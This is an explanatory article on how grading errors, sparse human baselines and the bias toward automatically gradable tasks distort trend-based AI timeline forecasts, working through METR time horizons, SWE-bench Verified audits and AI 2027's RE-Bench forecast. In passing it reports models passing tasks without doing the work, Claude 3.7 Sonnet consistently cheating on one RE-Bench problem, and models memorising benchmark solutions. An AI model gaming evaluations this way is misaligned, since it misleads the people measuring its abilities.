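# How grading limits, human baselines and the choice of gradable tasks affect AI timeline forecasts

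## How a scoring error becomes an error in a forecast date

AI timeline forecasts are estimates of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, such as doing a month of a software engineer's work unaided or outperforming human experts at most intellectual jobs. Some forecasters poll researchers, and others reason from the computing power used in training. Many now make trend-based forecasts, in which they fit a line or curve to a score that testers have tracked for several years and read off the date when the trend reaches the level they care about.

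The score in such a forecast comes from a test that people write, grade and interpret, and they make mistakes. The answer key may contain wrong answers, nobody may have timed how long an expert needs for the hardest tasks, or the test may leave out work that a computer cannot grade. These problems can create measurement artifacts, which are features of the trend that come from how the evaluator measured it and not from what the AI can do. Some artifacts move a forecast by weeks and others by years, mostly because of the arithmetic that turns scores into dates.

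Trend-based forecasts mostly start from one of three inputs. The simplest is a percentage score on a single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a grading rule. Percentages cannot rise forever, so forecasters usually fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling:

s(d) = L / (1 + e^(−r(d − m)))

Here s(d) is the score at date d, L is the ceiling, r sets how steeply the curve climbs, and m is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. While scores are low, many values of L fit the data about equally well, so the forecaster has to assume a ceiling. 100% is a natural choice, but it may be wrong.

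Another input is the time horizon, which converts test results into hours of human work. It comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. The remaining input is a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that such an index can draw on far more tests than METR does, but its units mean nothing outside the index. Hours of human work are easier to grasp, which helps explain why forecasters and journalists cite the time horizon more readily than other trends.

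### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A mid-length task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. A typical eight-hour task is to speed up a financial simulation thirtyfold by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

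METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the nth root of the product of n times), which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable baseline.

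Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and code marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, such as how fast a program runs, METR set the pass mark at roughly the level the human experts reached.

The results for one model form a cloud of points: high success rates on short tasks, low ones on long tasks. METR fits a curve through them:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

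In this formula, p is the predicted probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's length in human time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own h and β, which METR's software fits to make the observed passes and fails as likely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

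The same curve gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had an h of 59 minutes, and its results imply a β of about 1. Its odds of success on a 15-minute task were therefore close to 4 to 1, a probability of about 80%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, and forecast dates depend a good deal on which success threshold is used.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can keep working. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

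In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The estimated doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

### From the trend to a date

Suppose the horizon is h0 at date t0 and doubles every D. By date T it will have grown to h0 · 2^((T − t0)/D). A forecaster who wants to know when it reaches some target H sets that expression equal to H, takes the base-2 logarithm of both sides, and rearranges:

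T = t0 + D · log2(H/h0)

The term log2(H/h0) is the number of doublings remaining. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and the target was a month of work, which they put at 167 hours. That is about eight doublings, and at 218 days each, the target date falls 4.8 years after o1's release.

If a test overstates what AI systems can do, h0 is too high, fewer doublings seem to remain, and the forecast is early, meaning its date falls before the event. If the test understates what they can do, the forecast is late.

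Forecasters can also use the formula in reverse to predict the horizon at a fixed date, as Cotra (2026) did in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A little under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative, so in the terms used here it looked late. The evidence was weak, though, because the confidence interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

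### Constant errors, slope errors and errors that grow with task length

If a scoring error multiplies every horizon by the same factor k, the formula counts log2(k) too few doublings, and the forecast date moves by D · log2(k), where D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, overstating horizons twofold makes the forecast four months early. The shift is the same whether the target is a week or a decade of work.

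Constant errors therefore do fairly little damage to a forecast, and they matter less the faster the trend. Correcting a tenfold overstatement of time horizons removes 3.3 doublings, which delays the forecast date by nearly two years at seven months per doubling but only 13 months at four. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that AI agents would still complete tasks of days or weeks within a decade even if their absolute numbers were off by a factor of ten. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between human baseliners would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts dates by about five months at a four-month doubling time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

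A constant error can also cancel entirely. If METR's baseliners take twice as long as they should on every task, and the forecaster sets the target in those same baseliners' hours, then H and h0 both double and their ratio is unchanged. The error remains if H and h0 are on different scales. METR's baseliners have little background on the code they work with, so a target stated in an experienced employee's hours needs to be converted to METR's scale.

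Errors in the doubling time shift the forecast date more than errors in the horizon, because the formula multiplies them by the number of doublings left. In Kwa and colleagues' o1 example, halving the horizon delayed the one-month date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its first task suite (TH1) with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and measured many of the same AI models again.

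| Model | 50% horizon, TH1 (minutes) | 50% horizon, TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in any one horizon. But the older models' horizons went down and the newer models' went up, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes about seven doublings. That would take 1,149 days at the old doubling time and 913 at the new one, which is about eight months sooner. For a one-month target of 167 hours, the difference is less than four months.

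The models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and the new doubling time lay within the old confidence interval. The essay *METR Time Horizons* still treated the faster growth as the most relevant news in the release. It said the current rate suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), although it also predicted that growth would slow again.

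The pattern in the table suggests errors that depend on task length. If a suite overstates long tasks more than short ones, the measured horizons of weak models stay roughly correct while those of strong models are inflated. The trend stays straight but changes slope if the error grows evenly with the logarithm of task length, and it bends if the error is concentrated at one end.

The effect of a scoring error on a forecast depends on how wide a range of task lengths the trend covers. Suppose the longest tasks are scored as twice as long as they should be relative to the shortest. A trend that runs from one second to just under three hours spans a 10,000-fold range, or 13.3 doublings. One of those doublings is spurious, which changes the slope by about 7.5%. If the same twofold error occurs between 1 hour and 16 hours, one of only four doublings is spurious. If the measured doubling time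 were 131 days, the true one would be about 175, and the slope error alone would make a forecast for 2,000 hours about ten months too early.

METR's two suites show the same contrast between long and short spans. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days with either suite, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models. Only the more recent trends diverged, and forecasters most want to use those because they suspect that progress has sped up.

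Errors of this kind have occurred in both the estimates of human completion times and the statistical analysis. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects, using estimates of how long an engineer slightly familiar with the code would take to fix each bug. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks over a similar period. They attributed the difference to the time estimates, which were too low mainly for the easiest bugs. This made weak models look weaker than they were, so the horizon appeared to grow faster. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

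Even perfectly measured human times may also be an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this difficulty for each of METR's tasks and compared it with the task's human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

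The true trend may also not be straight. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth to METR's results, and all four matched the existing data equally well. For a horizon of 125 years, the straight-line version gave a date between mid-2031 and late 2033, and a version that curves upward gave one between mid-2028 and early 2032. Because the shapes fit equally well, a modest artifact at the long end could easily be mistaken for a real acceleration or hide one.

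### Where the errors come from

Most of the artifacts that matter for forecasts come from faults in grading, the cost of human baselines, or the preference for tasks that a computer can grade.

Faults in grading create a grader ceiling, the highest score a perfect system could get given wrong answer keys, broken tests or a grader unable to recognise better work. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a flawless model that never guesses the faulty answer scores 95%, and there is no date for a forecast of when AI will reach 98%. People therefore usually expect grader ceilings to make forecasts late, but grading faults can also make them too early. When METR built TH1.1, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring code had errors, or a model could easily pass without doing the work. Passing without doing the work inflates a model's horizon.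 Wrongly failing a model can inflate it too. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Stray failures on easy tasks, including those caused by a broken grader, flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks.

Human baselines are expensive, especially for long tasks. The original paper used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. Evaluators therefore have few long tasks and time people on only some of them. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for 5. The shortage of long tasks tends to make forecast dates too late. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable, and a forecaster who starts from the last reliable reading may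 start too low. Estimating human times for long tasks instead of measuring them more likely makes forecast dates too early. According to METR's March note, the longest estimates in a noisy set are probably too high, because extreme values usually partly reflect error. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, which METR's public data can neither confirm nor rule out. If they did, long tasks appear shorter than they are, the measured trend is too shallow, and forecast dates are too late.

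Gradability selection means that tasks whose success can be checked easily and automatically are over-represented in trend data. People usually expect it to make forecast dates too early, since AI developers can train most effectively on the same kind of task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and is rewarded when they work, which is much easier to arrange when a program can check the result. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that harder-to-check work may not have seen the same speed-up. METR has begun to test this directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which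 summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found no useful designs among the AI evaluations that models proposed, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

How far a forecaster should move the date depends on whether AI's lag on hard-to-grade tasks is fixed or growing. If AI is weaker on these tasks by a fixed factor, the error stays constant at a few doubling times. If the gap is widening, the slope is wrong for these tasks and the error grows with every year of extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues found some support for a fixed gap. They rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a need for real-time coordination. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but among tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the cleaner ones. However, code could grade all of the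 tasks, and none scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

Naam (2026) defends the harsher reading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal figures from two AI companies. At 80% success, METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap is constant, it amounts to a little over five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam also reports that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026, which would make it a slope error as well. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's composite index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

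## Forecasting when a benchmark will be completed if its answer key has errors

Forecasters usually predict when AI systems will complete a benchmark by fitting a logistic curve to past scores and extending it up to its ceiling, L. On a test scored in percent, the choice of L can determine whether the forecast includes a completion date at all. Forecasts of time horizons don't need a ceiling because time horizons have no upper bound.

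A forecaster can set L in three ways. The first is to assume that it is 100%. The second is to estimate it statistically from past scores, together with the curve's steepness and midpoint. The third is to have experts audit each test item, then subtract from 100% the share of items on which a correct answer is marked wrong.

### Assuming that the ceiling is 100%

Rearranging the logistic formula gives s/(L − s) = e^(r(d − m)), where s is the score, L the ceiling, d the date in years, r the steepness and m the midpoint. The left-hand side is the odds of success relative to the ceiling. Its logarithm, the log-odds, rises by r every year, so steady progress appears as a straight line if L is right.

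Suppose a model's odds of success on valid items start at 1:1 and triple each year, and 10% of the benchmark's items have wrong answer keys, so the grader marks every answer to them wrong. The observed score is then 90% of the success rate on valid items.

| Year | Success on valid items | Observed score | Log-odds if L = 100% | Yearly step | Log-odds if L = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | −0.20 | | 0 |
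| 1 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 1.45 | 0.72 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 86.8% | 1.88 | 0.43 | 3.30 |

With the correct ceiling of 90%, every yearly step is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. If the ceiling is wrongly set at 100%, the steps shrink by more than half in two years, so steady progress looks like a slowdown.

A forecaster who draws a straight line through the four log-odds in the 100% column will predict a score of 95% about 4.3 years after the start. The observed score will never pass 90%, so it will not reach 95% then or later. The predicted date is also too late as a forecast of what AI can do, because models reached 95% on the valid items after 2.7 years, before the last test in the table.

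An error in the assumed ceiling, L, shifts the forecast more when the target score is close to the ceiling. If two early scores of 10% and 25% are a year apart, lowering L from 100% to 90% delays the predicted date for a score of 50% by less than three weeks, but delays the date for 85% by more than nine months.

### Estimating the ceiling from past scores

Estimating L from early scores is unreliable, because well below the midpoint a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, whatever its ceiling.

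If models score 10%, 25% and 50% in successive years on a benchmark with no errors, a logistic curve through those scores has a ceiling of exactly 100%. A third score of 48% would lower the fitted ceiling to 84%, a score of 45% would lower it to 68%, and a score of 52% would raise it to an impossible 121%. Yet on a test of 500 items, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about two points. Someone who trusted the 84% ceiling might conclude that AI had a built-in limit and would never score 90%. But if the odds of a correct answer kept tripling each year, models would reach 90% two years after the third test.

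The choice of S-shaped curve adds further uncertainty near the top of the score range. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents' scores rise as they spend longer in an environment, compares several such curves and finds that they fit almost equally well. The researchers chose the logistic curve on theoretical grounds, because what an agent has already unlocked helps it to unlock more, while the shrinking remainder limits further gains. Curves that fit almost equally well can also give different completion dates. The cumulative form of the bell curve can stay within one percentage point of a logistic curve everywhere. But a logistic curve on which the odds triple each year takes 4.2 years to go from 50% to 99%, while the matching bell-curve version takes 3.6.

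Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute predicts fairly well how accurately a model will guess the next word of a text. Benchmark scores are much noisier, and researchers have struggled for years to predict them. Some first predicted next-word accuracy from compute, then used that accuracy to predict the benchmark score.

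Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether curves of this kind hold over time. Using thousands of openly available models, they fitted a logistic curve, with its own floor and ceiling, to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. They estimated the curve from models in one period and checked it against models from the next. If the curve holds, about 98% of the newer models should fall below it.

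On four of six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, newer models kept exceeding the limit. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the top score for models with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, rose from about 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

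A ceiling estimated from the early mathematics scores would therefore have been far too low. Errors in the answer key could not have caused that ceiling, because a fixed set of wrong answers limits later models as much as earlier ones. A ceiling that stays constant is harder to interpret, since a real limit on models of a given size and a faulty key both produce a flat line. The successful predictions were also easier to make than a forecast of when a benchmark will be completed, because Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only within the range of compute they had fitted it to, while a forecaster has to extrapolate beyond the data.

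### Early audits of SWE-bench Verified and the 88% forecast

Checking the items directly should settle the question, and researchers have checked SWE-bench Verified more thoroughly than most benchmarks. Each task gives a model the code of a public Python project and a description of a problem, usually a bug. The model writes a fix, and two sets of hidden tests grade it. One checks that the fix works, and the other that it has not broken anything else.

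The original SWE-bench (2023) contained many tasks with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, selected from 1,699 that had each been independently reviewed by three software developers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 developers took part.

SWE-bench Verified still contained errors. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the five best entries on the public leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. Including tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved raises the estimate to 10%. Brand and Denain settled on 5% to 10%, which puts the ceiling on scores between 90% and 95%. They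 noted that they had judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound on the error rate.

In a survey run by the publication AI Digest, 421 people predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The record was 55% when the survey opened and 71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the survey, reports that the median forecast was 88% and the final result was 80.9%.

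Some respondents argued that coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that AI companies were working hard to raise this score. Another argument was that benchmark scores follow a logistic curve and rise quickly once they reach the "steep part of the s-curve". These respondents forecast scores close to 90%, where they expected saturation, meaning that the best systems score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them.

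The argument about the steep part of the curve was weaker than it looked. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, which is 45% if the ceiling is 90%. At 71.7%, it is rising at only about two-thirds of its maximum rate. To get from 71.7% to 88% in a year under a 90% ceiling, the odds of success on valid tasks would have to rise elevenfold, compared with threefold under a 100% ceiling. Many respondents probably did not calculate this and just picked a number a little below the plateau they expected.

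Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores had not come closer to 90%. It discounted faulty tasks as the cause because the estimated error rate was only 5% to 10% and at least one model in Epoch's own runs had solved 87% of the tasks. It suggested that models still fell short on some problems or that the gap was due to chance, and advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much.

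### OpenAI's 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) offered another explanation. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

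The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were missing from the description. For example, one task asked for a program to read Python's type hints, but a working fix failed unless it added a function called get_annotation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

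That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500, or 16.4%. If all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. Counting tasks that are extremely difficult but possible may explain part of the difference from Brand and Denain's estimate.

The estimate of progress over those six months depends heavily on which ceiling is used. For each ceiling, the table below shows what the two scores imply about performance on valid tasks, and how long models would then need to reach 95% on those tasks if the odds of success kept growing at the same rate.

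| Assumed ceiling | Success on valid tasks at a score of 74.9% | Success on valid tasks at a score of 80.9% | Growth in odds over six months | Further months to reach 95% on valid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.9% | 80.9% | 1.4 times | 26 |
| 95% | 78.8% | 85.2% | 1.5 times | 17 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 89.9% | 1.8 times | 8 |
| 83.6% | 89.6% | 96.8% | 3.5 times | already reached |

If the lowest ceiling, 83.6%, is correct, progress had not slowed, and models had almost finished the valid part of the benchmark. The survey respondents' forecast of ability would also have been nearly right. They expected a score of 88% under a 90% ceiling, which implies 97.8% success on valid tasks. The actual score of 80.9% under the 83.6% ceiling implies 96.8%.

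### How models passed the audited ceiling

New results soon cast doubt on this explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials, compared with 80.8% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos Preview passed every valid task, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty.

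OpenAI had already seen signs that this was possible, because its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. Adding those to the 418 tasks without known faults gives a ceiling of 89.8%. In one case the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. The benchmark's tasks come from public code that AI companies use for training, and with some prompting, every model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of certain tasks or their official solutions. OpenAI, which calls this contamination, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other companies to do the same.

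Anthropic disputes that memorisation explains its result. It had an AI auditor compare each of the model's fixes with the official one and estimate the probability that the model had memorised it. It then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. At a setting that removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic also saw gains on internal tests that had never been in any training data. However, it acknowledged that the pattern of scores was consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

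A large real improvement and some help from memory are compatible, and both belong in a forecaster's formula. If f is the share of faulty items, p the success rate on valid items and q the pass rate on faulty ones, the score is:

s = (1 − f)p + fq

The earlier worked example set q to zero, which makes the ceiling a hard limit of 1 − f. If models can sometimes recall or guess the answer a faulty test accepts, the ceiling is 1 − f + fq instead. If newer models have seen more of the answers, q and the ceiling both increase, so scores can improve even if p does not change.

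None of the usual ceilings would have produced a good forecast in February 2026. Setting L to 83.6% or 90% would have ruled out a score of 93.9%. Setting L to 100% and assuming the pace of the previous six months would have put that score 22 months away, but a model reached it in about two. These forecasts were all too late, whereas the survey's median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 was too early. A model had passed 88% by April 2026, so the survey's error of seven percentage points amounted to no more than about four months.

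OpenAI had recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. The best model score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the benchmark, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Of these, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

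If models always failed those tasks, the best possible score would be about 70%, ten points below what one model had already scored. Part of the gap comes from tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the human engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Subtracting those tasks from the 249 still leaves a ceiling of only about 75%, so models must also have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions were unfair to them. This kind of audit counts faulty tasks, but a forecaster also needs to know how often models pass them.

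### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA

Question-and-answer benchmarks are simpler to grade than coding benchmarks, since a program or another AI model only has to compare an answer with the key. But if the key is wrong, a model is generally unlikely to give the same wrong answer, so grading errors limit the maximum score more firmly than in coding.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected them. Contributors first put each question to several leading AI models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this check. Experts then reviewed and refined these, and the organisers chose the final set.

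This filter tends to collect errors. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail, and the question passes as difficult. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts contained a wrong answer and the models "failed" all of them, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 sent to reviewers, or 27%. The reviewers would then have to catch them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The article covers an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers or showed them to be misleading.

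Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These counts overstate the effect on scores, because many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which graders ignore. AI models' scores rose by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points on the text-only questions as a whole, and by 30 to 40 points on those where they had corrected the question or the answer. The ratio between the two gains implies that the corrected items make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

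There is some reason for caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used answers from leading AI models to help find errors and propose corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrected key may still lean towards answers that models tend to give. The models also got between 8% and 20% of the corrected items right under the old key, so models can sometimes score on faulty items.

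A high score can set an upper limit on a benchmark's error rate without an audit. Mythos Preview scored 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The answer key can therefore be wrong on at most about 11 questions, unless the model memorised or guessed some of the key's wrong answers. By the same reasoning, its score on SWE-bench Verified shows that at most about 6% of those tasks are strictly impossible, which is near the bottom of Brand and Denain's range.

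Mythos Preview scored 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could search the web and run code. If the ceiling is 100%, its odds of success were 1.8 to 1. If a quarter of the exam has a faulty question or answer and models always fail those items, the ceiling is 75%, and its odds on the valid questions were 6.3 to 1. If the odds triple each year, the difference equals more than a year of progress.

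## AI 2027's forecast of when RE-Bench would be saturated

Some benchmarks have no maximum score, so a forecaster fitting a logistic curve to the results has to choose where the curve will level off.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In a supporting forecast, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would develop a superhuman coder. They defined this as a system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

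AI 2027 uses two methods to forecast when AI will reach the level of a superhuman coder. One extends METR's time horizon trend. The other, benchmarks-and-gaps, forecasts when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, and then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. Lifland gave the second method significantly more weight.

### The RE-Bench scoring scale

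METR built RE-Bench from seven open-ended problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 or speeding up code for a graphics chip. The working code supplied with each problem scores 0, and a human expert's reference solution scores 1. A model's overall score is its average across the problems.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that on one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a script's run time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. If the scale is logarithmic, so that every halving of the run time earns the same number of points, this result would score about 1.6.

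Human experts had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and about one attempt in ten scored above 1.22. The best AI system in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 using a "best-of-K" setup, in which a model makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of RE-Bench's seven problems because their scores were unreliable. Models could do well on one by luck if they had enough attempts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently cheated on the other.

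AI 2027 defined saturation of RE-Bench as a score of 1.5. This seemed comfortably achievable because METR estimated a range for the highest achievable score on each problem, and the midpoints of those ranges averaged 1.67. A score of 1.5 would beat roughly 95% of human attempts, and AI 2027 estimated that the best human would average about the same.

### From saturation to a superhuman coder

Next, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. They set its floor at 0 and used a bell curve of possible values for its ceiling, centred on 2.0, with about two-thirds of the probability between 1.75 and 2.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 "sometime in 2026". They thought this might be slightly too early, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

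An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still lack much of what a superhuman coder needs. The benchmark's problems take people about eight hours, involve little existing code, and come with a scoring function that the model can use at any time. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates.

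| Gap | Lifland (median months) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

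The estimate for the first gap is itself a time horizon forecast. Lifland assumed that a model that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 hours, and that this would need to grow to roughly two weeks of work to close the gap. That is about five doublings, at a median of about three months each.

The estimates for the other gaps are closer to guesses. For working without ready-made feedback, Lifland supposed that removing best-of-K would set progress back by 1 to 18 months. Lifland multiplied this by 2 to 10, because removing best-of-K goes only part of the way to tasks that are really hard to grade. Lifland then kept only 10% to 50% of the result, because better skills at long projects would already have closed much of the gap. OpenAI's o3-mini combined these ranges into one of 0.8 to 45 months, which Lifland judged about right.

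Lifland and Jurkovic ran a simulation that drew values from all these ranges thousands of times. They assumed that AI would speed up its own development along the way, and that growth in computing power and research staff would slow around 2029. The median arrival date for the superhuman coder was December 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

### titotal's criticism of the ceiling

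In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast and its code, then refitted the logistic curve and let the data determine the ceiling. The curve levelled off close to the scores models had already achieved, which implied that RE-Bench was almost saturated and that AI would never reach a score of 1.5.

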